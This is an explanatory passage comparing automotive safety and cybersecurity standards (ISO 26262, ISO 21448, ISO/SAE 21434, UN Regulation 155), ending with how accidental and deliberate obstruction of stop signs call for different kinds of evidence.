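ISO 26262 can use ordinary failure rates because component failures aren't chosen to cause crashes. For the most critical functions, its target is fewer than one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. ISO 21448 covers situations that a car can't handle even though it has no fault, including foreseeable misuse. Mileage is useful evidence for these situations because low sun and worn signs appear in recorded ordinary driving about as often as they will in later use.

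One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack's feasibility by the effort it requires, much as the Common Criteria point system does. A new public attack tool can therefore quickly raise the rating, even if the car has a perfect safety record. The standard doesn't require engineers to estimate how often attacks will happen.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 155, including those in the European Union, require manufacturers to manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and to monitor and respond to attacks. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and its example is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The United States does not apply the regulation.

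The boundary between the standards is awkward for physical attacks on perception because the same error can fall on either side, depending on intent. Graffiti that happens to hide a stop sign belongs under ISO 21448, while a sticker designed to hide it is a security matter. Some remedies work for both, such as checking the camera against a map of known stop signs, but the two cases need different evidence. For graffiti, engineers can estimate how often cars encounter it and how often those cars miss the sign. For the sticker, engineers need to search for the design that works best against their own car, then test whether the car still stops.
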